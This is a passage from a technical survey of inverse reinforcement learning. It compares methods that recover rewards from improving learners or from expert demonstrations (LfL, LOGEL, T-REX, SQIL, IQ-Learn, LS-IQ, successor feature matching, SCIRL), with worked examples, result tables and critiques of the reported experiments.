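| Ring road and tunnel | 4 | −0.88 | 0.45 |
| Ring road and bridge | 0 | −4.88 | −3.55 |
| Town centre | 3 | −0.55 | −0.55 |

Judged by log π₂ alone, the centre is the best route, as the driver's behaviour also suggests. But the driver's probability of choosing the tunnel at the second junction has just risen from 50% to 98%. The divergence there is 1.33, and the formula adds it to the reward for the ring road, the action that leads to that junction. With this correction, the tunnel route beats the centre by exactly 1, as it does under the true reward. An observer who trains a policy on the recovered reward will therefore prefer the ring road while the driver still prefers the centre.

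Watching more improvements does not remove the shaping, because each one gives the same reward plus some shaping term. If the true reward depends only on the state, the observer can remove the shaping by searching for a state-only reward and a shaping function that together match the recovered values. In deterministic environments, this recovers the true reward up to a constant, as in AIRL.

### From exact policies to recordings

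In practice the observer has only batches of recorded states and actions, one from each of the learner's successive policies. Jacq and colleagues' algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit a policy to each batch by maximum likelihood, with an entropy term that keeps it from becoming too deterministic.
2. For each pair of consecutive policies, train a network to predict log π₁ − log π₂ for the recorded actions from the state alone. Those actions come from π₁, so the average that the network learns is the KL divergence.
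3. Clone the last batch, and use the logarithm of the cloned policy as the initial reward.
4. Adjust this reward, together with one shaping function per improvement, until reward plus shaping matches the formula's value on every recorded transition.
5. Train a policy on the finished reward.

The first four steps are ordinary curve fitting on fixed data, so they need no simulator or new trajectories. Reinforcement learning runs only once, at the end. The reward in step 4 has a fixed target, so the cycling in the two-road game cannot occur. The learner, training on the true reward, has already produced the series of policies that the reward-policy loop would otherwise have to produce. The method therefore saves computation only for an observer who has such a learner to watch.

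### Results in a grid world

Jacq and colleagues first checked the theorem in a small deterministic grid with α = 0.3, where they knew both policies exactly. The learner started with a uniformly random policy, which scored −19.7, and made one soft improvement, which raised its score to 0.72. A policy trained on the reward recovered from that single improvement came within about 10⁻¹³ of the best possible score, 5.68.

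They then replaced the exact policies with 1,000 recorded state-action pairs per improvement and tried four kinds of learner. The observer always modelled the learner as making soft improvements with α = 0.7. Scores are averages over ten runs:

| Learner's algorithm | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Improvements observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
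| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

Estimating the policies from recordings lowers the observer's score. Even when the learner actually used soft policy iteration, the observer closed only a third of the gap between the learner's score and 5.68. With Q-learning, the observer scored below the learner. Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer outperforms or equals the learner whatever algorithm the learner uses. The Q-learning gap is smaller than the spread between runs, so "equals" is fair, but the observer gained nothing from watching 50 updates. The result for random improvements is less surprising than it looks because Jacq and colleagues generated those policies by mixing the uniform policy with the optimal one, so the recordings already contained part of the optimal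 policy.

### Results on simulated robots

For the robot tasks, the learner trained with PPO, which keeps its policy fixed while it collects data, so each batch the observer saw came from a single policy. An algorithm such as soft actor-critic, which can update after every action, would make it harder to tell the policies apart. The observer saw 2,048 state-action pairs per update, one thirty-second of what the learner had collected. It watched an early stretch of training, such as updates 10 to 20 for Reacher and 30 to 40 for HalfCheetah. It then trained its own policy on the recovered reward for 30 updates, or about 2 million steps, starting from a clone of the learner's last observed policy.

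The table puts the first observed policy at 0 and the last at 1. The columns for AIRL and for Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) contain scores that Jacq and colleagues copied from the original papers:

| Task | LfL | AIRL | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 1.54 ± 0.11 | none | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.40 ± 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Ant | 1.53 ± 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Hopper | −0.99 ± 0.78 | none | 0.99 |

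The stated aim was for the observer, without access to the true reward, to do better than the agent it had watched. It did so on three of the four tasks.

LfL's scores can't be compared directly with those of AIRL and DAC, because a score of 1 means matching a learner that stopped early for LfL and a near-optimal expert for the other two. Suppose the learner had reached 1,000 points and the expert 5,000, both from a starting score of 0. LfL's 1.40 would then be 1,400 points and AIRL's 1.01 would be 5,050. The data differ too, since AIRL had 50 expert trajectories and DAC at least four. AIRL and DAC are also designed to match their expert, so a score near 1 is a success for them. Jacq and colleagues acknowledge most of this and say the result is to be expected.

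LfL's score does come from a policy trained on a frozen reward, which is the stricter test. But neither the policy nor the reward was trained from scratch. Jacq and colleagues trained the reward network for 3,000 gradient steps to clone the last batch and only 1,000 to explain the policy changes. The cloned reward, log π, is highest for the actions the learner chose most often, so a policy trained on it alone would lose much of the learner's random variation. Losing it might be enough to raise the score. The paper reports no run with the initial reward alone, so it is unclear how much the observer learned from the improvements.

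The cloning step is necessary in large environments. Without it, the fit in step 4 ended in local minima where the reward did not generalise to unseen states. When the reward and shaping are tables or linear functions, the fitting problem is convex, so this does not happen.

On Hopper, the observer scored below the first observed policy, by about as much as the last observed policy scored above it. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot's frequent falls early in training made the states after a fall seem rewarding. The shaping could produce this effect. In the daily trip example, the true rewards were 1 and 0, but the recovered ones were −0.205 and −1.205. If the driver could end the episode and receive 0 from then on, doing so would be the best choice under the recovered rewards but the worst under the true ones. Shaping is harmless only if it also covers the state after the episode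 ends, a problem that DAC's absorbing states address. Jacq and colleagues left this problem for future work.

### Which assumptions matter

A wrong α does little harm if the learner makes soft improvements. The recovered reward is proportional to α, so assuming 0.7 when the true value is 0.3 multiplies the reward by about 2.3 but doesn't change how policies rank by return. If the observer also trains with an entropy weight of 0.7, it gets the same policy as it would using 0.3 for both. If it trains with a weight of 0.3 instead, the policy is less random than it should be.

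The assumption of soft improvement matters more, because after a full soft improvement the new probabilities depend on π₁ only through its Q-values. PPO and other policy-gradient methods make only a small change to the old policy, so the new one keeps most of the old habits. Suppose a driver starts out taking the ring road on 10% of mornings, although it is better than the centre by 1. The log-odds of taking it are −2.20, and a small improvement raises them to −2.02, or 12% of mornings. Applying LfL's formula to the new probabilities gives the wrong result that the centre is better by 2.02, because those probabilities reflect the old habit far more than the change. This error probably matters less when the learner's habits are already fairly good, as they may have been in the robot tests, which skipped the earliest updates.

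Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use similar data with a weaker assumption. Their method, T-REX, needs only a ranking of trajectories from worst to best. It fits a reward under which the better trajectory of each pair has the higher total:

```
P(second is better) = exp(R₂) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )
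```

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the learned reward along the two trajectories, and the fit maximizes the probability of the known rankings. A reward of zero everywhere, the oldest degenerate solution in IRL, gives every ranking a probability of one half, so fitting to rankings rules it out. T-REX also fits its reward once, without using the environment, and then trains one policy.

In their robot experiments, Brown and colleagues saved a PPO learner's policy after every 5 training steps, recorded a trajectory from each, and kept only the worst ones, ranked by true return. Policies trained on the reward T-REX inferred from these often scored more than twice as high as the best recorded trajectory. T-REX also learned good policies when the only information was that the learner was improving gradually, if unevenly. It does not need the learner's actions, an entropy weight or a model of how the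 learner updates, but it loses the guarantee of recovering the true reward. If the rankings come from time alone, anything that becomes more common during training can receive a high reward, including side effects that the learner was never rewarded for.

### Ramponi and colleagues: a regression on gradient steps

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, replace soft improvement with the assumption that the learner follows the gradient of its expected return. Their method, called LOGEL, also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of discounted feature counts. If θ are the policy's parameters, w the reward weights and η the learning rate, one update is

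```
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ · Gₜ · w
```

Each column of the matrix Gₜ shows how one feature count would change with the policy's parameters. The observer knows both sides of this equation except for w, and can find it by least squares:

```
minimise over w:   Σₜ ‖ (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) − ηₜ · Gₜ · w ‖²

solution:          w = ( Σₜ ηₜ² GₜᵀGₜ )⁻¹ · Σₜ ηₜ Gₜᵀ (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)
```

This gives the right answer for the driver who was slowly switching to the ring road. Let p be the probability that the driver takes the ring road, and θ its log-odds. A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and this factor is 0.09 at p = 0.1. With a learning rate of 2 and a true reward of 1, θ rises by 2 · 0.09 · 1 = 0.18, from −2.20 to −2.02. Dividing the observed change in θ by 2 · 0.09 recovers the reward of 1. The old habit no longer distorts the result, because the regression uses only the change in the policy.

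The learner doesn't have to improve, because the direction of a gradient step reveals the reward even when the step is so large that it lowers the return. Ramponi and colleagues consider this an advantage over LfL, since people also have setbacks as they learn.

With real recordings, the observer has to estimate all the quantities in the regression. LOGEL clones a policy from each batch to get θ, and estimates Gₜ from the same trajectories with a standard policy-gradient formula. The learning rates are usually unknown too, in which case a single step determines only the product of learning rate and reward, because a learner with half the rate and twice the reward would move in the same way. With several steps, LOGEL alternates between computing the best rates for the current w and the best w for the current rates. This is again an alternating loop, but each half applies a formula to fixed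 data and neither trains a policy.

Ramponi and colleagues bound the error in w for known policies and learning rates. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories used to estimate the gradients. Observing more updates reduces only part of the error, since noise in the estimated gradients causes a bias that does not average out. A second bound, for a single update with a cloned Gaussian policy, becomes infinite as the learner converges. This happens because the gradient is zero at an optimum, so the policy stops changing and there is no update from which to infer the reward.

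In a grid world with five areas of different reward, LOGEL recovered the reward weights from one update when it had enough trajectories, and from several updates when it had only five short trajectories per policy. Ramponi and colleagues also compared it with LfL on four learners, using cloned policies. LOGEL recovered the reward for all four, including three that did not follow the gradient. LfL failed with the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL with Q-learning and soft value iteration.

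They also tested Reacher and Hopper, using updates 10 to 20 of a PPO learner and ten runs per method. This time the observer's policy started from the learner's initial policy instead of a clone of its last policy. LOGEL found a good reward for both tasks, although training on its Reacher reward was slower. LfL failed on Hopper again. T-REX, with trajectories ranked by time, succeeded on Hopper and failed on Reacher.

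However, LOGEL had an advantage on Hopper. Its reward had two features, the distance moved since the last step and the squared size of the action. The task is to move forward as fast as possible, so the first feature nearly describes the goal, and LOGEL had little to learn beyond its sign and relative weight. LfL and T-REX had to learn a neural network from raw inputs. The results show that LOGEL can work when the learner only roughly follows the gradient, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the gradient model and how much from well-chosen features.

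### Learners whose policy changes after every trajectory

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, keep the gradient assumption but represent the reward with a neural network. They also consider a learner that updates its policy after every trajectory, so the observer has only one short trajectory from each policy, which is too little data to clone that policy. They address this with bundle behaviour cloning, which pools B consecutive trajectories and fits one policy to the bundle. They then train the reward network so that reward times policy gradient matches the change from one bundle's policy to the next.

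A larger bundle contains more data, but from policies that differ more. If ε is the largest change in action probabilities from one policy to the next, T the length of a trajectory, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ a small failure probability, Sivakumar and colleagues bound the average squared error of the cloned policy by

```
4γ(B−1)ε/(1−γ)  +  4·log(|Π|/δ)/(B·T)  +  2ε²(B−1)²
```

The middle term falls as the bundle grows, and the other two rise. The bound is of little use for the paper's experiment, which used B = 15 and γ = 0.999. With those values, the first term is about 56,000ε. The squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00002. A learner that changed so slowly could shift its action probabilities by at most about 9 percentage points over the experiment's 5,000 trajectories, too little to get from random behaviour to a good policy.

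In the experiment, the learner had to cross a 7 by 7 grid to a goal worth 20, with penalties of 2 to 5 on the other squares. Its 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps gave 333 bundles. A new policy trained on the recovered reward scored 57.84 ± 0.95, about the same as the 57.46 ± 4.20 for one trained on the true reward. The observer could recover the rough shape of the reward from only the first 50 bundles, though Sivakumar and colleagues give no score for a policy trained on that estimate.

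The method requires the learner's learning rate, and its results depend somewhat on the observer's guess about the learner's network. The learner's policy had 16 hidden units, and cloning it with 8 or 24 units worked equally well, but the score fell to 46.86 with 32 units and was between 52 and 55 with extra layers. Different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so a change in the cloned weights need not match the change in the learner's. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce this problem by starting each clone from the previous one and using only the last layer of weights. They did not run LOGEL or LfL for comparison.

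The gradient idea also works outside reinforcement learning. *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) considers an observer who sees noisy gradients from any learner minimising a cost function, and reconstructs that function while the learner runs. The observer can learn about the cost function only where the learner goes. In the follow-up, *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learners therefore add random noise to their steps and occasionally restart, which spreads their gradients over more of the space.

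### How much a learner can reveal

Much of the later theory concerns bandits, problems with a single state in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a random reward. An expert who always picks the best option reveals nothing about how bad the others are. A beginner has to try the others, and how soon they give up on each one depends on how bad it is.

Guo and colleagues show how far this can go. If the learner tries an inferior option n times on average, then in the worst case the error in its estimated reward is at least

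```
(1/16) · min( 1, 1/√n )
```

even for an observer who knows the learner's algorithm and the value of the best option. Halving this minimum error takes four times as many tries, and every extra try costs the learner reward. An efficient learner is therefore a poor source of information about what it avoids. For two standard families of bandit algorithms, Guo and colleagues give estimators that match this limit using a single recording.

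They also give an example where an observer can learn only which option did best. A learner picks options at random for a fixed period and then stays with the best one. It explores a great deal, but its exploration doesn't depend on the rewards, so an observer who sees only the actions can't tell how much better that option was. For the observer to learn more, the learner has to react to rewards as it goes along, as LfL and LOGEL both assume it does.

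Guo and colleagues use a single recording, which they contrast with LfL and LOGEL, where many trajectories are needed to estimate each policy. They also say that earlier work on demonstrators who are still improving has no guarantees for finite data. This is true of LfL, but Ramponi and colleagues give finite-data bounds for LOGEL.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing the learner's algorithm. They assume only that the learner has no regret, meaning that its average regret goes to zero. The observer can then identify good actions by copying the learner's most recent action, but cannot in general recover the reward. Their proof uses a learner that always picks the first option. This learner has no regret whether that option is the only one with a reward or all options are equally good,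 so an observer can never tell which is the case.

The observer can recover the reward if the learner's choices approach probabilities proportional to exp(βR), where R is the true reward and β is a known constant. The observer counts how often the learner has picked each option and takes the logarithms of the counts. If the learner's total error after T rounds grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error goes to zero. In problems with many states, the same approach recovers Q-values instead of rewards. It ignores the order of the actions, so the learner's progress makes recovery harder instead of providing information about the reward. The guarantee requires the learner to keep making mistakes forever, at rates that reflect how bad they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this is not a realistic model of people with limited abilities.

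In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover how much better the learner currently believes one option is than another, rather than the true rewards, because a learner acts on its beliefs. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) had earlier estimated both the true reward parameters and the learner's changing beliefs. The difference between beliefs and true values also matters for LfL, because its theorem assumes that the learner knows its exact Q-values. A real learner estimates them, and errors in those estimates change its behaviour and therefore the recovered reward.

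Petriconi and colleagues prove that recovery is exact for a class of randomised algorithms if the observer knows the choice probabilities in each round. With estimated probabilities, the calculation becomes unstable as the learner settles on one option. LfL's formula has the same weakness because it takes the logarithm of a probability. With α = 1 and two options, estimating a probability of 50% as 50.5% changes the recovered difference in reward by 0.02, while estimating 99% as 99.5% changes it by 0.70.

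They therefore use only rounds in which the learner's choice and its eventual favourite both have a reasonable probability, such as 40% in one experiment. In simulations with four options and 2,000 rounds, the share of usable rounds grew at first and then shrank towards zero as the learners converged. This method therefore has to discard recordings of an expert who has finished learning, which are the data standard IRL relies on.

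## SQIL, IQ-Learn and successor features: training only one of the two

Jacq and colleagues could fit their reward once because another agent had already produced the series of improving policies. Most observers have only recordings of the expert. An algorithm can still avoid alternating between reward and policy by training one of them and getting the other from a rule or a formula.

### SQIL: a reward of 1 or 0

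*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) fixes the reward in advance instead of learning it. The method, soft Q imitation learning, puts the demonstrations into the learner's replay buffer with a reward of 1 for every transition, and gives a reward of 0 to every transition the learner collects itself. It then runs ordinary soft Q-learning on batches with equal numbers of demonstration and learner transitions.

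With α = 1, any Q-function implies a reward, which follows from rearranging the equation for Q:

```
r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[ V(s′) | s,a ]        with  V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)
```

SQIL looks for the Q-function that minimises

```
average of (r_Q − 1)² over the demonstrations  +  average of (r_Q − 0)² over the learner's transitions
```

High values spread backwards from the demonstrated states to the states that lead to them, so a learner that strays has an incentive to return, unlike in behavioural cloning.

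The reward is fixed for each stored transition but not for each state-action pair. When the learner does what the expert did, the same pair appears in the buffer with both rewards, and the Q-function learns their average. In the two-road example, where the driver takes the ring road on 70% of mornings and the learner does so with probability p, the averages are

```
ring road:  0.7 / (0.7 + p)          centre:  0.3 / (0.3 + 1 − p)
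```

These are exactly the outputs of GAIL's best discriminator. SQIL therefore approximates adversarial imitation without training a discriminator, but its effective reward still changes as the learner's policy changes. At p = 0.1, the rewards for the two roads are 0.88 and 0.25. At p = 0.7, both are 0.5, so, as in GAIL, an entropy bonus makes the learner settle below the driver's 70%, at 54% with an entropy weight of 1 and at 65% with a weight of 0.1.

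Reddy and colleagues noticed this decay in the reward for copying the expert, which occurs as the buffer fills with expert-like transitions labelled 0. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations keeps the effective reward from decaying to zero, and they advise stopping once the training loss levels off. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) object in *IQ-Learn* that the target for a given pair depends on which source the sample came from, so training can become numerically unstable near the solution. In the two-road example the average target has an equilibrium, so the instability there would come only from sampling noise.

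SQIL also has a close connection to behavioural cloning. Cloning with a soft Q-function minimises −log π(a|s) = V(s) − Q(s,a) on the demonstrations. Adding a penalty λ·r_Q² gives, for each recorded step,

```
V(s) − Q(s,a) + λ·r_Q²  =  [ V(s) − γV(s′) ]  +  λ( r_Q − 1/(2λ) )²  −  1/(4λ)
```

when transitions are deterministic. At λ = 1/2, the squared term is SQIL's, with a target of 1. Without discounting, the terms in square brackets cancel along a trajectory except for V(s₀). SQIL is therefore cloning with a penalty on the size of the implied reward, minus the V(s₀) term. Dropping that term seems to help. In Lunar Lander, with starting positions that the demonstrations never covered, SQIL landed successfully in 89% of episodes and the full version in 66%.

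The same experiment showed that SQIL needs transitions from the learner's own policy. Without them, the success rate fell to 12%, and with transitions from a random policy instead, it was 47%. In a racing game played from images, Reddy and colleagues turned the car 90 degrees at the start, a position absent from the demonstrations. SQIL scored 375, compared with 480 for the expert, −45 for cloning and −97 for GAIL. However, the Lunar Lander figures come from the best 100 consecutive episodes of each run, so they would not show a later decline. Reddy and colleagues did not prove that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure, and left recovering a reward to future work.

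### IQ-Learn: one function for both reward and policy

IQ-Learn keeps Ho and Ermon's version of the maximum-entropy IRL problem, including its penalty on the reward, but searches over Q-functions instead of rewards. Garg and colleagues compute the reward from Q with the formula for r_Q, rather than choosing a reward and training a policy on it. Searching over Q-functions loses no generality, because each reward has exactly one soft Q-function.

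After this change of variables, the inner maximisation over policies is already solved. By construction, Q is the soft-optimal Q-function for r_Q. The best policy is therefore proportional to exp(Q), and its return plus entropy bonus is the soft value of the start state. Substituting both gives a problem in Q alone:

```
max over Q  { E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ φ( Q(sₜ,aₜ) − γ E[V(sₜ₊₁)] ) ]  −  E[ V(s₀) ] }

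φ(x) = x − c·x²
```

The function φ combines the reward with its penalty. Here the penalty is c times the squared reward on the expert's state-action pairs. Other choices of φ correspond to other distances between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures.

The penalty prevents extreme rewards and also connects the value of an action to the states that follow. If c is zero, the V terms cancel along the expert's trajectories and the objective is the log-likelihood again. With an unrestricted Q-function, that is behavioural cloning, which ignores the environment. The squared term keeps the connection because it does not cancel, but it also introduces a bias. In the two-road example, the learner takes the ring road on 61% of trips at c = 0.5 and on 68% at c = 0.05.

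Chen and colleagues describe SQIL and IQ-Learn as regularised versions of the same likelihood objective. This is true of IQ-Learn, but it is true of SQIL only if we ignore the V(s₀) term that SQIL leaves out.

Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in a tabular Q if φ never decreases. With the squared penalty, φ decreases for large rewards. They show that the solution is still unique in this case, but not that the objective is concave everywhere.

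Estimating V(s₀) from start states alone made the network overfit those states. Garg and colleagues use the same cancellation to replace this estimate with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over transitions from any policy. They take half of the transitions from the learner's buffer and half from the demonstrations. The change to an existing soft Q-learning program takes about 15 lines of code.

With one demonstration per task, IQ-Learn reached 93% to 100% of the expert's score on five simulated robots. On Humanoid it scored 5,227, compared with 381 for Discriminator-Actor-Critic and 233 for GAIL. With 20 demonstrations of Atari games, it scored 19 on Pong, where the expert scored 21, and 320 on Breakout, where the expert scored 376. On BeamRider it reached only 70% of the expert's score.

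Garg and colleagues also compared the rewards IQ-Learn recovered with the true ones, and found correlations of 0.99 on Hopper, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong. This test is lenient: GAIL's reward had a correlation of 0.90 on Hopper, even though a fully trained GAIL discriminator gives every action the same reward. In a small grid world, IQ-Learn recovered much the same reward as maximum-entropy IRL and was more than three times faster.

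### What the reward read off Q contains

IQ-Learn gets a reward from a trained Q-function by computing Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for an observed transition. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this reward depends on the environment's dynamics, which makes it hard to use in a new environment.

The earlier example with a tunnel and a bridge shows how serious this can be. The town centre is worth 3, and the ring road leads to a tunnel worth 4 or a bridge worth 0. The soft value of the choice between tunnel and bridge is 4.02, so Q for the ring road is 4.02 and the recovered reward is 4.02 − 4.02 = 0, which is correct. If roadworks then send ring-road drivers straight over the bridge, the remaining value after taking the ring road is 0, and the same formula gives a reward of 4.02 − 0 = 4.02 for taking it. A new policy trained on this reward takes the ring road on 73% of trips, as before the roadworks,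 whereas a policy trained on the true reward would take it on 5%.

Training a new policy on the reward Q(s,a) − γV(s′) means solving for a Q-function that equals this reward plus γ times its own soft value at the next state. The old Q-function is a solution whatever the next state is, because V(s′) cancels. The old policy is therefore soft-optimal in every environment with the same states and actions, and the reward transfers nothing beyond that policy. This is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' transfer test, in which IQ-Learn's reward failed on the disabled ant. Averaging the reward over next states in the original environment and then keeping it fixed avoids the cancellation, but the usual shaping ambiguity remains. The averaging also requires either a model of the environment or a separate reward network, which Garg and colleagues suggest as future work.

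### The second moving part

The closed form for V requires a sum over all actions. This sum is easy to compute when the actions are a few buttons on a game controller or the words in a language model's fixed vocabulary, and researchers have since applied IQ-Learn to text. When actions are continuous, as with a robot's joint torques, the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. IQ-Learn then trains a separate policy network with soft actor-critic and replaces V with that network's return plus entropy bonus.

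This brings back alternation, now between Q and the policy. If the policy lags behind Q, its value in a state is too low by its KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy. Suppose Q implies taking the ring road 73% of the time but the policy network still chooses at random. The value of that junction is then 0.12 too low, and without discounting, the implied reward for any action leading there is 0.12 too high. Garg and colleagues point out that their policy always moves towards the soft-optimal one for the current Q, even where the gradient of the shared objective would move it away. They therefore argue that training converges with enough steps, but their argument does not account for errors in the networks.

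Other groups have had less success with the method. The table gives IQ-Learn's score as a share of the expert's, with one demonstration:

| Task | Original paper | ML-IRL paper | PIRO paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 82% | 31% |
| Walker | 97% | 74% | 55% |
| Ant | 93% | not reproduced | 61% |
| Humanoid | 98% | not reproduced | 34% |

Both later papers promote competing methods, but neither group matched the original result on any task it ran. For the robots, Garg and colleagues themselves mention slowing the updates to the value targets, lowering the policy's learning rate in complex environments, and applying the reward penalty to the learner's transitions as well as the expert's.

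### LS-IQ: bounding the values

The last of those adjustments is the starting point for Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*. IQ-Learn's theory penalises rewards only on the expert's data. For a given learner, the best reward is then

```
r = ( 1 − ρ_π/ρ_E ) / (2c)
```

which has no lower limit. If the expert takes an action 0.1% of the time and the learner takes it 50% of the time, the reward at c = 0.5 is −499. Penalising both sources equally changes the best reward to

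```
r = (1/c) · ( ρ_E − ρ_π ) / ( ρ_E + ρ_π )
```

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. In the same example it is −1.99.

Al-Hafez and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, the objective with this penalty is equivalent to a least-squares problem with a target reward of 1/c for the demonstrations and −1/c for the learner's transitions. This is SQIL with different constants, so IQ-Learn's practical version and SQIL are closely related, although IQ-Learn came from an adversarial objective and SQIL from cloning.

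Fixed targets also bound the Q-values. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, rewards lie between −2 and 2, so returns lie between −200 and 200. A neural network's Q-value estimates can drift outside that range because each estimate serves as a target for others, and in IQ-Learn they often did. LS-IQ clips the Q-value targets to the range. It estimates the entropy bonus with a separate critic because the bounds apply only to the reward part.

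Recordings of walking robots usually stop at a time limit, so nothing fixes the level of the Q-values. LS-IQ therefore also sets the target for every expert action directly to the maximum, which is 200 in this example. Al-Hafez and colleagues concede that this no longer solves the original problem and that they can justify it only intuitively, but it improved performance significantly in their ablations.

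IQ-Learn also assigns zero value to whatever follows the end of an episode. With rewards of −2 per step, a learner that keeps walking badly can expect a return of about −200, whereas falling over immediately gives a return of only −2. LS-IQ instead values a final state as if its target reward were received forever, which gives −200 if the learner reached the state and 200 if the expert did. In a small navigation task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, IQ-Learn did not reach the goal consistently, but the corrected version did.

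Penalising the learner's transitions makes the penalty depend on the policy, so exp(Q) no longer gives the exact solution of the inner problem. Al-Hafez and colleagues derived an extra critic to correct this but found that it made little difference.

They tested LS-IQ on five standard simulated robots and a model of the humanoid Atlas, with up to 25 demonstrations in the main comparison. It matched or outperformed GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. The version of IQ-Learn that uses its objective directly did badly on Atlas, Walker and Hopper. This supports the diagnosis, since falls end episodes for those robots. LS-IQ worked almost as well without the expert's actions, which it inferred with a model trained to predict the action between two successive states. The comparison favoured LS-IQ somewhat, because they tuned its c and entropy weight for each robot but used published settings for the baselines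 on the standard robots. *RIZE* (2025) continues this work on reward penalties with adaptive regularisation.

### Successor features: the gap itself as the reward

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, train a policy and compute its reward from a formula. Like Abbeel and Ng, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s). The imitation gap is then w·(μ_E − μ(π)), where μ_E and μ(π) are the feature expectations of the expert and the learner. Among all weights of a given length, those pointing in the direction of μ_E − μ(π) make the gap largest. No search for a reward is necessary, and the algorithm uses

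```
w = μ_E − μ(π)
Q(s,a) = w · Ψ(s,a)
```

Ψ(s,a) is the vector of successor features, the discounted feature totals the learner can expect after action a. A network learns them much as a critic learns returns, with one output per feature. When w changes, multiplying Ψ by the new w immediately gives the new Q-values, whereas GAIL's critic has to relearn its estimates when the reward changes. The network still has to update the successor features as the policy changes.

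Improving the policy on this reward is gradient descent on half the squared distance between μ_E and μ(π), so the learner minimizes one function instead of playing a two-player game. In the two-road example with one feature per road, the ring road's advantage is 2(0.7 − p). With a policy step of 0.1, the error shrinks by 20% a round and the learner settles at 70%. The ordinary loop cycles because w carries over past gaps between expert and learner, but here w depends only on the current gap. This also means that w is zero once the learner matches the expert, so no reward remains at the end.

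Jain and colleagues learn the features during training by requiring them to predict the next state after a given action. They tested the method on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration, ten runs per task and no access to the expert's actions. Its average score was 16% higher than its competitors', and it beat cloning and IQ-Learn, which were given those actions. With a weaker policy optimiser, it did almost as well, while the adversarial baselines did considerably worse. All episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so the tests avoided the problem of early endings.

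Jain and colleagues conclude that the method is no less stable than the reinforcement-learning algorithm inside it. The results with the weaker optimiser support this, but ordinary reinforcement learning has a fixed reward, whereas here the gap and the features keep changing. The learner also still has to find the expert's states by exploring, and they suggest adding expert resets to help.

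## CSIL and LFIRL: recovering the reward in a fixed sequence of steps

In SQIL, IQ-Learn and successor feature matching, the training target still shifts as the learner's behaviour changes. A stricter way to remove the loop is to split the problem into stages and complete each one only once. Jacq and colleagues did this with recordings of an agent that was still learning, and the methods below use recordings of an expert.

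### Classification in place of policy training

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s). The expert's Q-function is then w·μ_E(s,a), where μ_E(s,a) is the expert's successor features rather than the learner's. The algorithm, SCIRL, first estimates μ_E. It then trains a linear classifier to predict the expert's action in each state by choosing the action with the highest w·μ_E(s,a). The classifier's weights w are the reward weights. The classifier is unlikely to learn a zero reward, because that would give every action the same score and its predictions would be no better than chance. Estimating μ_E means evaluating one policy, which is much easier than repeatedly searching for the best one.

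Recordings of the expert don't show what happens after other actions. SCIRL can assume that any other action only delays the expert's by one step, so that action's feature totals are γ times the expert's. This assumption is crude, since it makes all untried actions equally bad, and the classifier then only has to make the expert's return high in every recorded state. It still worked in a simulator of a busy three-lane highway. With about 100 recorded transitions, the optimal policy for SCIRL's reward did as well as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which used an exact model of the traffic and 70 rounds of policy training. SCIRL took about a hundredth of the time. A plain classifier with 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL with about ten.

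Klein and colleagues also bound how far the expert can be from optimal under the recovered reward. If μ_E is exact and the classifier is wrong in a fraction ε of the expert's states, the shortfall is at most

```
C · 2γ · ε · R / (1−γ)²
```

where R is the largest absolute reward and C, which is at least 1, measures how much more often other policies can visit a state than the expert does. With C = 1, γ = 0.9 and an error of 1%, this is 1.8R, and no two policies can differ by more than 20R. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198R out of a possible 200R, so it guarantees almost nothing.

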